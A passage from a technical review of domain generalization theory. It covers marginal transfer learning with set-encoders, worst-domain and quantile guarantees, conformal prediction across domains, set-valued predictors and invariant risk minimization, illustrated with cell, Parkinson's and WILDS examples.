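The results in the small-n rows may also be worse because the training marginals were very noisy and the test marginals almost exact. A rule learned from noisy marginals can be wrong for exact ones, as with the noisy domain means in the previous section.

Pooling had an error between 49.11% and 50.43% in every setting, no better than guessing. It should have done better, because the best fixed rule for this design, a vertical line through the centre, mislabels less than half of every ellipse. If the ellipses are five times as long as they are wide, that rule is wrong on about 31% of points on average. Either the pooled baseline was badly fitted or the experiment differed from its description, so the errors around 30% in the table are not evidence that the method was using the marginal.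 The two lowest errors are evidence of this, because no fixed rule can get below 12.5% on average, whatever the shape of the ellipses.

### Patients, launches and cells

On the three realistic problems, the marginal gives only partial information about the best predictor, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, and the gains vary.

The first data set has about 200 voice recordings from each of 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease, recorded by a device in their homes. The task is to predict a clinician's symptom score, and seven patients served as the test set in each run. The second data set has 50 simulated launches, each of which is a domain, with ten used for testing. In each launch, two small satellites go up together on a random orbit, and the task is to identify which satellite produced each radio measurement on the ground. The third data set has blood cells from 30 donors,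 ten of whom were used for testing. It is separate from the 2011 paper's data on 35 patients.

| Data | Training domains | Examples per domain | Marginal transfer | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's (typical error in score points) | 10 | 28 | 14.95 | 13.78 |
| Parkinson's | 35 | 58 | 7.62 | 11.65 |
| Satellites (error rate) | 10 to 40, averaged | 5 | 7.91% | 7.64% |
| Satellites | 30 | all | 3.86% | 5.32% |
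| Cells (error rate) | 10 | 2,048 | 9.56% | 9.57% |
| Cells | 20 | 16,384 | 8.63% | 9.33% |

For Parkinson's, marginal transfer learning does much better than pooling once there are enough patients. It improves a lot with more recordings, while pooling hardly improves. With only ten patients and 20 to 28 recordings from each, pooling did better. The results are noisy. With 20 patients, the error of marginal transfer learning went from 11.17 to 13.81 and then to 9.85 as the number of recordings rose from 41 to 49 to 58.

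The satellite results have the same pattern on a smaller scale. With five measurements per launch, pooling did slightly better on average. With all the training data, marginal transfer learning matched pooling at 10 launches and beat it by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points at 30 and 40. Blanchard and colleagues call its error much lower than that of pooling, which overstates the difference in most of the table.

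Marginal transfer learning gains least on cell classification, the problem that motivated it. With 20 donors, it was better by 0.7 to 0.9 points at every sample size from 1,024 cells up, and the number of cells made no clear difference. All runs used the same ten test donors, so repeating the experiment does not show how much the gain depends on the choice of test donors. Blanchard and colleagues also kept only the two of eight cell classes whose proportions were consistent across donors. This excludes problems where the proportions shift, and a marginal might help to detect such shifts.

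### Neural networks that take a set of inputs

A neural network can replace the kernels. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, use a *set-encoder*, which applies one network to each of n unlabelled inputs from a domain and averages the results. A second network makes the prediction from this average and x. The average serves the same purpose as the kernel mean embedding, but its features are learned instead of fixed. During training, each labelled example is paired with n other inputs from its own domain, and the two networks are trained together.

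Müller and colleagues list other neural versions, which differ mainly in how they process the set. Marvin Zhang and colleagues use a convolutional network in *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2021). Gupta and colleagues use a transformer in *Context is Environment* (2023), so the order of the inputs can matter too.

Müller and colleagues ask when the set adds anything to x. Let E be the domain, S the set of unlabelled inputs and Y the label. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; S | X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning S when X is already known, and it is zero if S adds nothing. Once the domain is fixed, S is independent of x and its label, so S can be informative about Y only by being informative about E. This gives

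$$I(Y;S\mid X)\le\min\big\{I(Y;E\mid X),\;I(E;S\mid X)\big\}.$$

So the unlabelled set S is useless if the domain makes no difference to the label of a given x, as under covariate shift, or if x alone already identifies the domain. When S identifies the domain exactly, it is as good as knowing E, and it helps whenever the label still depends on the domain once x is known.

When the set does not identify the domain exactly, it can be useless even if both quantities on the right are positive. In a version of their counterexample, domains 1 and 2 both have inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, and domain 3 has inputs between 1 and 3. Below 1, the label is always 0 in domain 1 and always 1 in domain 2. Above 1, all three domains agree. The set distinguishes domain 3 from the other two, and knowing the domain would determine the label of an input below 1. But such an input can come only from domains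 1 and 2, which the set cannot distinguish because they have the same input distribution.

Müller and colleagues check the criteria on real data by training five models. Three predict the label, one from x alone, one from x and the set, and one from x and the true domain. The other two predict the domain, one from x alone and one from x and the set.

| Data | Set size | Domain identified from one input | Domain identified from the set | Does the true domain help predict the label? | Does the set? |
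|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five overlapping clusters | 32 | 86–91% | 100% | yes | yes |
| Synthetic images | 128 | 44–50% | 98–99.6% | yes | yes |
| OfficeHome (photographs and drawings of objects) | 4 | 86.2% | 98.5% | no | no |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 4 | 99.7% | 100% | no | no |

In the clusters, the outcome rises with x within each domain but falls with x in the pooled data, a case of Simpson's paradox. In the synthetic images, the target is an object's size, and each domain adds its own constant to the size visible in the image.

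In both synthetic problems, the set also helped on a left-out domain. For the clusters, this relied on linear models, which suit how the data are generated. More flexible models sometimes failed when the left-out cluster lay at the end of the row and they had to extrapolate. The criteria concern information and don't cover how many domains a learner needs in order to use that information. Müller and colleagues leave generalization bounds to later research.

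### Recognizing an unfamiliar domain

The summary of the set can also be used to detect new domains. Müller and colleagues measure how far a new set's summary lies from its five nearest neighbours in the training data. They treat the domain as new if this distance is above the 95th percentile of distances for held-out sets from the training domains. This threshold therefore also flags about 5% of sets from known domains.

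They tested the idea on bicycle rentals, predicting hourly counts from the weather with the seasons as domains. When they trained on every season except winter, the squared error in winter was 6.08 for a model that used only x and 5.7 for one that used the set, compared with 2.21 and 2.09 on the known seasons. The set hardly improved the predictions, but its summary separated winter from the known seasons perfectly. The features of single inputs scored 58% on that task, where guessing gives 50%.

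A detector like this can also choose between two models. On ColoredMNIST, a model that used colour was 84.6% accurate on the known domains and 10.2% on a domain where the colours were reversed. A model that ignored colour was about 73% accurate on both. Using the first model on familiar domains and the second on unfamiliar ones gave 84.1% accuracy on the known domains and 73.1% on the reversed one. The detector needed sets of 1,024 images for this. Müller and colleagues also assumed that a model that ignored colour was already available, and they trained theirs on data in which colour had no relation to the label.

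In the two-stage model, every test domain is new, so differing from all the training domains is not in itself a sign of a problem. A detector that can distinguish winter from three other seasons might flag every future domain drawn from μ. A better threshold would come from leaving out each training domain in turn and measuring its distance from the rest. Doing this properly takes more than three or four domains.

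### Pooled and domain-informed training

Zhu and colleagues compared pooled ERM with *domain-informed ERM*, which minimizes the same training error but gives the model the side information as an extra input.

Their test closest to marginal transfer learning was to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon product reviews, with each reviewer as a domain. The training data had 245,502 reviews by 1,252 reviewers, and the test data came from 1,334 others. The domain-informed model was also given 20 more reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The gain is about the size of the variation between runs of pooled ERM (1.1 points). A person's writing seems to predict only weakly how many stars they give.

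The gain was much larger on data where annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Pooled ERM reached 49.1%, three methods that use domain labels only in training reached 48.1% to 49.1%, and domain-informed ERM reached 90.5%. The extra input was a profile of the annotator, including age and the region where they grew up, so the result doesn't show whether unlabelled samples help. The gain is also surprisingly large for demographic information. Before relying on it, one would want to know whether any test annotators also labelled training sentences, since a detailed profile can identify a person.

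On PACS, where one classifier suits all four styles, the extra input was a short description of the style. It added 0.4 to 1.6 points of accuracy with small pretrained networks and 0 to 0.8 with large ones. In all three families of networks, the gains were smaller for larger networks, as the theory suggests when a single classifier is best for every domain.

### Finding out before building anything

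A laboratory with labelled data from a few dozen patients can check in advance whether an unlabelled sample from a new patient is likely to help. It leaves out one patient at a time, fits the pooled model to the others and records the model's error on the patient left out. It then tests whether a summary of each patient's unlabelled cells, such as the mean and variance of each attribute, predicts that error. The test should use different patients from those used to fit the prediction.

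The total error can mislead in both directions. Suppose calibration shifts the readings up in half of the patients and down in the other half, and the pooled cut-off sits in between. The error could be 15% for every patient, leaving no variation to predict. But the mistakes would be false positives in one half and false negatives in the other, and a patient's average reading would show which kind to expect, so the check should treat the two kinds separately. Conversely, a dim laser might blur some patients' readings and make their labels unpredictable. The marginal would then predict the error well, although no classifier could reduce it.

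The number of domains limits this check. With 20 patients as the domains, the correlation between a summary and the error must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With four domains, as in most image collections, it must reach 0.95.

If the check looks promising, the direct test is to train both models and compare them on left-out domains, giving each domain equal weight however many examples it has. An easy control is to give the adaptive model a sample from the wrong patient. If its error doesn't rise, its advantage over pooling came from something other than the sample, such as a more flexible class of predictors.

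## What can be guaranteed for most new domains, and not only on average?

The guarantees so far bound the average error over new domains, which can be low even when a rule fails completely on a few of them. A rule that labels every cell correctly in 95% of patients and every cell wrongly in the other 5% has an average error of 5%, the same as a rule that mislabels 5% of the cells in every patient.

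The average error limits how many domains can have a high error. If a fraction p of domains have an error above τ, they alone contribute more than pτ to the average, so p must be below R_μ(f)/τ (Markov's inequality). With an average error of 5%, fewer than 25% of patients can have an error above 20%, and fewer than 10% can have an error above 50%.

### Adding the spread between domains

A better limit is available if we also know how much the error varies. Let s be the standard deviation of R_P(f) over domains drawn from μ. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, states that with probability at least 1 − γ a new domain P satisfies

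$$R_P(f)\le R_\mu(f)+s\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}.$$

Li and colleagues use this step to turn a bound on the average error into one that holds for most domains. Suppose the average error is 0.10 and the standard deviation across domains is 0.05. Then the error is at most 0.10 + √19 × 0.05 ≈ 0.32 for at least 95% of domains, and at most about 0.60 for at least 99%. Markov's inequality gives a limit of 0.10/(1 − 0.95) = 2 for 95% of domains, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

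The value is as high as 0.32, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, because Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution of errors. One distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the example has an error of about 0.09 on 95% of domains and about 0.32 on the other 5%. If the errors followed a bell curve, 95% of domains would have an error below about 0.18.

In practice, nobody knows s. The invented rule from the first section has 1% error on most patients and 41% on a tenth of them, which gives a standard deviation of 0.12, but a training sample that misses the difficult tenth shows no spread. Li and colleagues warn that choosing a predictor with a small spread on the training domains doesn't ensure a small spread over μ.

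They replace s² with something the earlier theorems control. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so their squares are no larger than the errors themselves, and the variance is at most the average risk. If A is an upper bound on the average risk, the limit for most domains becomes

$$A+\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,A}.$$

With γ = 5%, the limit from Cantelli's inequality is below 1 only if A is below 0.048, and in that range Markov's inequality gives a smaller limit, A/γ. For A = 0.01, the Cantelli limit is 0.45 and the Markov limit is 0.20. Cantelli's inequality is therefore useful only when something separate is known about the variance, as for a predictor known to have the same risk in every domain, where s is zero.

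Li and colleagues also argue that a strategy that works well on average should work well on the worst domains, because their bound rises whenever A does. The two bounds do rise together, but it doesn't follow that the errors do.

### Choosing the predictor with the best worst domain

Dwork and colleagues give a counterexample to pooled ERM that uses two predictors. The steady one has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and the uneven one has an error of 0 on half of the domains and 0.5 on the rest. More data makes pooled ERM more likely to pick the uneven one, because its average error is lower (0.25). If the learner knows the exact error of both on each training domain, it picks the uneven one about 75% of the time with 20 training domains and 97% of the time with 100.

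If the laboratory can tolerate an error of 0.3 but not 0.5, this is the wrong choice. Dwork and colleagues therefore aim directly at the first section's goal for most domains. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the learned predictor should have an error above τ on at most a fraction γ of new domains.

The only assumption about the domains is that some predictor f\* in F does reasonably well on essentially all of them. It needn't be the best predictor for any single domain, and the learner doesn't have to know which one it is. For example, f\* could be like an expert doctor who trained at a few large hospitals and can still treat patients in a remote region reasonably well.

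The learner picks the predictor whose worst training domain is least bad:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\;\max_{i\le N}\;\hat R_{P_i}(f).$$

In the example, this min-max rule picks the steady predictor unless all the training domains come from the half where the uneven predictor makes no errors. With five training domains, the chance of that is 3%.

The learner needs on the order of (V + ln(N/δ))/ε² labelled examples from each training domain to estimate the error of every predictor in F on that domain to within ε, where V is the VC dimension of F. (*Rural Readiness* reduces the amount of labelled data needed when an adversary chooses the domains.) Suppose f\* has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε on every domain, where α is a gap used later in the proof. The worst estimated error of f̂ is no higher than that of f\*, and each estimate is off by less than ε, so the true error of f̂ is below τ −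 α on every training domain.

### From passing in training to passing on new domains

f̂ might still have passed the N training domains by luck. A predictor that fails on more than a fraction γ of all domains passes N random ones with probability below (1 − γ)^N. For γ = 5%, this drops below 5% at N = 59, so 59 domains are enough to check one predictor chosen in advance. If F has M predictors, the probability that at least one such bad predictor passes all N domains is below M(1 − γ)^N. A class of 1,000 predictors therefore needs 194 domains, only about three times as many.

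The share of domains where the predictor fails falls as 1/N here, while the gap in the earlier theorems falls as 1/√N. The faster rate comes from assuming that f\* passes on every domain. The learner can then choose a predictor that passes on every training domain, and a predictor that fails on many other domains is very unlikely to do that.

Most classes in use have infinitely many predictors, so counting them doesn't work. Dwork and colleagues count the patterns of passing and failing that F can produce. They say that F *shatters* a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some predictor in F has an error below τ − α on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. The *domain shattering dimension* d is the size of the largest set that F can shatter. (In this section d always means this quantity, and V is the VC dimension.)

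A small invented example uses the rule "call the cell a lymphocyte if its CD45 reading is at least t", with readings from 0 to 3. In patient A, 60% of cells read 0 and are not lymphocytes, and 40% read 2 and are. In patient B, 60% read 0 and are not lymphocytes, 20% read 1 and are, and 20% read 3 and are not. The errors are:

| Cut-off t | Error on A | Error on B | Below 0.25 on |
|---|---|---|---|
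| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | both |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | A only |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | neither |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | B only |

With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the cut-offs produce all four patterns, so they shatter {A, B}. If these are the only two domains, d is 2. Passing on A gives no information about B, because cut-offs 1 and 2 both pass on A but only one of them passes on B. A learner that has seen both patients will choose t = 1.

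If the laboratory accepts an error of τ = 0.45, no cut-off fails on either patient. The dimension is then 0, and there is nothing to learn from more domains. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, lets each domain have its own threshold between low and high error. It would still count the differences between 0 and 0.4, although none of them matters at this τ.

### The upper bound and partial concepts

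For a class with domain shattering dimension d, the min-max learner satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(\hat f)>\tau\big]\le O\!\left(\frac{d\ln^2N+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

The proof treats each domain as a point and each predictor as a classifier of domains. A predictor marks a domain "fail" if its error there is above τ, "pass" if its error is below τ − α, and leaves it blank in between. A classifier that may leave some points blank is a *partial concept*. We know that f̂ passes every training domain, so we need to show that, with high probability, no predictor in F passes every training domain while failing on more than a fraction γ of all domains.

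1. Imagine drawing N more domains from μ. If a predictor fails on more than a fraction γ of all domains, then with probability at least one half it fails on more than γN/2 of the new ones.
2. Shuffle all 2N domains and split them at random into a training half and a new half. For one fixed pattern with that many fails, the chance that every fail lands in the new half is at most (1 − γ/4)^N.
3. Count the patterns. Without blanks, a classical result, the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, limits them to (2eN/d)^d. It doesn't apply to partial concepts. Dwork and colleagues use a theorem of Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran, by which one can fill in the blanks so that at most (2N)^{O(d ln 2N)} patterns remain.
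4. Multiply the probability from step 2 by the number of patterns, require the result to be at most δ/2, and solve for γ.

The main term in the bound is the logarithm of the number of patterns, which is of order d ln² N. One of the two factors of ln N comes from the blanks. The argument does not assume that there are only two labels, so it also covers more classes and numerical labels.

The min-max learner doesn't use τ or α, so one run gives a family of guarantees. A looser τ comes with a smaller d, and so a smaller share of domains above the threshold.

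In practice, a single odd domain can decide which predictor the learner picks. If one laboratory reversed its labels, every sensible predictor does badly there, and the learner will pick whichever does least badly on the reversed labels. The theorem excludes such domains by assumption. Its proof only needs f\* to do well on the N domains drawn, so rare exceptions are tolerable if N is small. But if one domain in a thousand is an exception, 200 training domains will include at least one with probability 18%, and this probability rises as more domains are collected.

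The assumption also fails for the evenly split annotators in the first section, because every rule that uses only the text has an error of at least 0.5 on one of the two groups.

### How few domains could be enough

A lower bound on the number of training domains can't hold for every family of domains. If no two domains share any inputs, one classifier can be right on all of them, so a learner that knows the family needs no training domains, even if d is large. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a few domains to the family before proving their bound.

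The construction starts with a domain P₀ on which every predictor in F is always right. In the CD45 example, P₀ could be a patient with no lymphocytes whose cells all read 0. Each shattered domain then gets a counterpart, which takes a fraction λ = (τ − α)/(1 − τ) of its examples from the original, with the labels reversed, and the rest from P₀. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.05, λ is 0.357. Cut-offs 1 and 2 have no error on patient A and an error of 0.357 on A's counterpart. Cut-offs 3 and 4 have an error of 0.4 on A and 0.214 on the counterpart. No rule of any kind has an error below 0.263 on both.

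The meta-distribution gives P₀ a probability of 1 − 4γ. It spreads the remaining 4γ evenly over d slots, and a coin flip fixes in advance whether each slot holds the original domain or its counterpart. One predictor in F still does well on every domain, whatever the coins say. But the learner has to guess the coin for each slot it hasn't seen, and only about 4γN of its training domains carry any information. The result is that

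$$\gamma\ge\frac{d}{16N},$$

together with a term of order ln(1/δ)/N. Adding the new domains leaves d unchanged.

Dwork and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to a factor of ln² N, but the numerical gap is large. For d = 30 and γ = 5%, the lower bound gives 38 domains, while the upper bound gives about 76,000 with its unstated constant set to one. The lower bound also applies to a stricter error threshold, 0.263 in this example, than the 0.3 that defines d. According to the theory, d is the quantity that matters, but a laboratory can't yet use the bounds to decide how many patients to enrol.

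### VC dimension and similar domains

The cut-off rule has VC dimension 1, yet it shatters two domains, and it can shatter more if the gap α is small. Dwork and colleagues build domains in which half of the examples are at 0 and the others are spread evenly over the points 1 to m, with labels that alternate. Moving the cut-off up by one point changes the prediction on one point, either from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. The error therefore alternates between 0.3 − 1/(4m) and 0.3 + 1/(4m), which are 0.25 and 0.35 for m = 5.

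A longer row of points gives more swings, but each is smaller. Shattering k domains takes 2^k cut-offs, so the swings shrink roughly as 2^(−k), and k can be about log₂(1/α). Combining V copies of the construction raises this to about V log₂(1/α).

They also prove that no class can do much better. For any family of domains,

$$d=O\big(V\ln(1/\alpha)\big).$$

Suppose F shatters k domains. Then F contains 2^k predictors, any two of which differ in error by more than α on some domain. A sample of order k/α² examples from each domain is large enough to estimate all those errors to within α/2, so any two of the predictors must label the combined sample differently. A class of VC dimension V can label a sample of that size in only a limited number of ways, and this number must be at least 2^k, which bounds k.

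So if a class is learnable on a single domain in the usual sense, it can also be used to learn a predictor that does well on most domains, provided some predictor in the class does well on all of them. The formula is of little use for neural networks, because V is usually far larger than any realistic number of domains.

The dimension can be much smaller than V when the domains resemble one another. Dwork and colleagues measure the distance between two domains by the largest difference in error, counting only predictors whose error is at most τ on at least one of the two. If every domain is within α/2 of one of k reference domains, then d is at most k. This is because when two domains are within α/2 of the same reference, a predictor with an error below τ − α on one has an error below τ on the other, so a shattered set contains at most one domain near each reference. For example, if a hospital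 network uses four models of instrument, and patients differ little between hospitals with the same model, d is at most 4 however complex the predictors are.

The distance still depends on the class of predictors. A very flexible class contains predictors that do well on one patient's cells and badly on another patient's almost identical cells, so almost no two domains are close for such a class.

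The guarantee from Dwork and colleagues covers a share 1 − γ of unseen patients, and only where one fixed rule works for everyone. They say it strengthens the result of Blanchard and colleagues because it covers all unseen patients instead of the average one, but marginal transfer learning, the approach of Blanchard and colleagues, is designed for patients who need different rules. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether an unlabelled sample from the new domain could reduce the number of training domains below d.

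### Minimizing a quantile of the error

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, drop the assumption that one predictor does well everywhere. Instead of fixing τ, they look for the predictor with the smallest τ that holds on a share 1 − γ of domains:

$$\min_{f\in F,\;\tau}\;\tau\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\le\tau\big]\ge1-\gamma.$$

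For a given f, the smallest such τ is the (1 − γ)-quantile of its error over domains. Setting the share 1 − γ to 1 gives the worst case, apart from domains with probability zero. Setting it to one half gives the median, and minimizing the median is the same as minimizing the average if the two agree for every predictor. In the two-predictor example, the uneven predictor's quantile is 0 at a share of one half and 0.5 at any higher share, so any share above one half selects the steady predictor. Laboratories with reversed labels would not determine the choice as long as they make up less than a fraction γ of the total.

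The learner must estimate the quantile from only N training errors. Eastwood and colleagues place a small bell curve on each error and add the curves up, a method called kernel density estimation. They then train the predictor to minimize the quantile of the smoothed distribution. Without smoothing, the estimate could never exceed the largest training error. For ten training domains with errors of 0.05, 0.06 and so on up to 0.14, a standard choice of curve width gives a 95% quantile of about 0.15 and a 99% quantile of about 0.17. These values depend on the assumed width, which ten domains are too few to confirm.

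They prove that the estimated (1 − γ)-quantile is close to the true quantile at a slightly lower share, for every f in F at once:

$$\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\,q_f(1-\gamma-\epsilon_2)-\hat q_f(1-\gamma)\Big|\le\epsilon_1,$$

where q_f and q̂_f are the true and estimated quantiles. The error ε₁ goes to zero as n grows, and ε₂ goes to zero as N grows. No assumption about the kind of difference between domains is necessary.

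Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains. For one predictor fixed in advance and no smoothing, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result for empirical distributions, limits ε₂ to at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). With 20 domains at 95% confidence, this limit is 0.30, so the estimated 95% quantile might be only the 65% quantile. Lowering the limit to 0.05 takes 738 domains.

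If a flexible network fits all its training domains perfectly, its training errors are all zero, and so are their spread, every estimated quantile, and the maximum error that the min-max learner minimizes. The estimates are then informative only when computed on domains that were not used in training.

### Calibrating on held-out domains

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single prediction with an interval or a set of labels, and chooses its size from the model's errors on held-out data. Earlier methods for several domains guaranteed a stated probability that the interval would contain the label of one random example from a random new domain. This guarantee is an average over domains, so 95% coverage allows intervals that miss every label in 5% of domains.

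Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, prove a guarantee for most domains. With probability at least 1 − γ, the intervals cover at least a share 1 − τ of the examples observed in the new domain. In their simplest method, for numerical labels, the steps are:

1. Set aside m of the N domains at random and fit a predictor f̂ to the others.
2. In each domain set aside, compute the absolute error |y − f̂(x)| of every example, and record the value Sᵢ that ranks ⌈(1 − τ)(n + 1)⌉-th from the smallest.
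3. Let q be the value that ranks ⌈(1 − γ)(m + 1)⌉-th among S₁, …, S_m.
4. For a new input x, report the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

The proof ranks the new domain's value S, which we cannot observe because the domain's labels are hidden, against the values of the other m domains. All m + 1 domains are drawn from the same process, so S is equally likely to have any rank (ignoring ties). The chance that S is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other values is therefore k/(m + 1), and the k chosen in step 3 makes this at least 1 − γ.

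For γ = 5% and m = 19, the rank is ⌈0.95 × 20⌉ = 19, so q is the largest of the 19 values. With 18 domains, the rank would exceed 18 and the interval would have to be infinite. For γ = 1%, the minimum is 99 domains. Each domain also needs at least 9 examples if τ = 10%. The predictor can be of any kind, including a neural network of any size, because f̂ is trained without the domains set aside. The method needs only *exchangeable* domains, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, which is a weaker condition than independence. Examples within a domain may depend on each other in any way.

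Nineteen is far fewer than the 59 domains needed to check one fixed rule because the 5% here covers the chance in drawing both the calibration sample and the new domain. With 19 domains, the share of new domains that fall short averages 5% over repeated calibration samples, but for a particular laboratory it exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, about 38%. With 59 domains and q equal to the largest value, that probability falls to about 5%.

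If domains are scarce, setting 19 aside leaves few for training. Duchi and colleagues also offer a version that fits N predictors, each leaving out one domain, and uses each predictor's errors on the domain it left out. The interval runs from the lowest of the N predictions minus q to the highest plus q. In their experiments on neurochemical measurements and species classification, this version tended to give smaller sets when there were few training domains, and the split version did better when there were many.

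Both versions can give wide intervals, because q has to suit the hardest domains. Duchi and colleagues narrow the intervals by resizing them with limited information from the new domain. They also prove that no method of this kind can guarantee coverage in each individual domain, although approximate guarantees are possible.

### Sets of labels

For classification, the prediction can be a set of labels, such as {lymphocyte, monocyte}. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, require that for each label, the set include that label for at least, say, 90% of the examples that truly have it. A domain passes if this holds for every label. Because the set of all labels always passes, some predictor always does well on every domain, which Dwork and colleagues had to assume. This is true even when the domains are annotators who disagree about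 what is offensive, since the set {offensive, not offensive} always contains the annotator's label. The drawback is that the sets may have to be large.

Let D be the VC dimension over domains, defined like the domain shattering dimension but with no gap between pass and fail. If the number of training domains N is of order (D + ln(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of training domains on which a predictor fails is within ε of its share under μ, for all predictors at once.

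For linear predictors with one input attribute, D is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more attributes, D is infinite, so this theorem gives no guarantee. The proof constructs any number of domains whose inputs lie on a circle. Rotating a half-plane adds a short arc on one side and removes one on the other, and the domains pass and fail in every combination.

This is compatible with the finite dimension that Dwork and colleagues derive for every class of finite VC dimension, because the two results differ in the gap α. In the construction, the recall of a passing domain exceeds that of a failing one by an amount that roughly halves with each domain added. With ten domains and a 90% target, the difference is about 0.002 percentage points, which is too small to detect in practice. If the gap were fixed, the dimension would stay finite, by the same sampling argument that links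 d to V.

Tsibulsky and colleagues restore a finite D by restricting the domains. They assume that the inputs with a given label follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with the same covariance up to a scale factor. If a linear set predictor passes every training domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ it fails on at most a fraction ε of new ones, provided N is of order

$$\frac{|Y|^2\big(p+\ln(|Y|/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

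for |Y| labels and p attributes. With three labels, ten attributes and ε = δ = 5%, and the constant set to one, this is about 50,700 domains. The estimate is probably much too high. The theorem covers only predictors with no failures in training, for which classical theory needs a number of order 1/ε, up to a logarithm, instead of 1/ε². The same calculation then gives about 2,700.

Their training method, SET-COVER, minimizes the average size of the sets, subject to the recall target for each label in each training domain. Each combination of domain and label has a penalty weight that rises while its recall is below the target. They compare SET-COVER with a method they call robust conformal prediction, which trains one classifier on the pooled data and computes a score threshold for each label in each training domain. A label enters the set if its score exceeds at least one domain's threshold,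 so adding domains can only make the sets larger.

They tested both on unseen domains from WILDS, a collection of data sets with real differences between domains. Each domain is a patient in the tumour scans, a combination of region and year in the satellite images, and a camera location in the wildlife photographs. The scans have two possible labels, and the other two data sets have three each. The table gives the share of test domains in which every label reached 90% recall, with the typical number of labels per prediction set in brackets.

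| Data | Pooled ERM, one label | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans | 63% (1.00) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Satellite images | 8% (1.00) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Wildlife photographs | 71% (1.00) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

SET-COVER improves on pooled ERM in all three with very few extra labels, although its result on satellite images varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points). SET-COVER still leaves 18% to 29% of domains below the target. Robust conformal prediction reaches 93% on the tumour scans, but mostly by returning both "tumour" and "no tumour" as possible answers, which is of little use to a pathologist.

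### Assumptions and numbers of domains

The next table lists how many domains each approach needs for a statement about 95% of new domains. In every row except the last, the statement must also hold with 95% confidence over the draw of the training domains.

| Approach | Assumption beyond random draws from μ | Domains needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed predictor that passes every domain | none | 59 |
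| Min-max learning over 1,000 predictors | one predictor does well on every domain | 194 |
| Estimated 95% quantile for one fixed predictor | none | 738, to fix the share within 5 points |
| Linear sets, three labels, ten attributes | Gaussian inputs for each label, same covariance up to scale | about 50,700, constant set to one |
| Split conformal intervals | none (exchangeable domains suffice) | 19, plus those used for fitting |

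The rows for a fixed predictor also apply to a trained one if the counted domains were not used in training. A laboratory with 100 patients could train any model on 41 and test it on the other 59. If the model's error is below τ on every test patient, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the error will be below τ for at least 95% of future patients from the same μ. To allow one failure, the laboratory would need 93 test patients instead of 59.

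## How do these guarantees relate to methods that look for invariance?

The guarantees so far let a predictor use any feature that helps on the domains μ produces. Much of the work on domain generalization since 2019 starts instead from the concern that a feature may predict the label in every domain seen so far and then mislead in a new one, so the learner should keep only features whose relation to the label stays the same.

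*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can do well in training by recognizing the landscape, but then miss a cow on a beach. Keeping the training domains separate helps show which features vary between them, and pooling the data hides this. If 80% of cow photographs have a green background in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and green is strong but variable, while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries.

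### Average risk and worst-case risk

The bounds in the earlier sections concern the average of R_P(f) over μ, or its value on most domains. Invariance researchers usually want to minimize

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal E}R_P(f),$$

where 𝓔 is a set of domains that they describe in advance. No domain in 𝓔 has a probability, so a rare domain counts as much as a common one. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the difference plainly. They don't aim for low expected risk over domains, because ERM already achieves that.

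The description of 𝓔 usually comes from a causal model. A *structural equation model* gives each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise, and a new domain arises when something replaces one or more of the equations. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any replacement that leaves the average label unchanged for given values of its direct causes and keeps the noise in the label within a finite range. In their example, X₁ causes the label Y, and X₂ is a reading taken from Y:

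$$X_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear rule on the pooled data is about 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂, with an average squared error of 0.94. The rule that predicts X₁ and ignores X₂ has an average squared error of 15, which is 16 times as large.

But 𝓔 also contains a domain in which X₂ always reads one million, as a broken sensor might. There the pooled rule is wrong by more than 900,000, while the rule that uses X₁ is unaffected. The X₁ rule is the only linear rule whose error stays bounded over all of 𝓔, and the only regression in the example with the same coefficients in every domain. For a laboratory whose sensors always work, the X₁ rule has sixteen times the error of the pooled rule and gives protection the laboratory doesn't need, but if the sensors sometimes break,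 the pooled rule is useless when they do.

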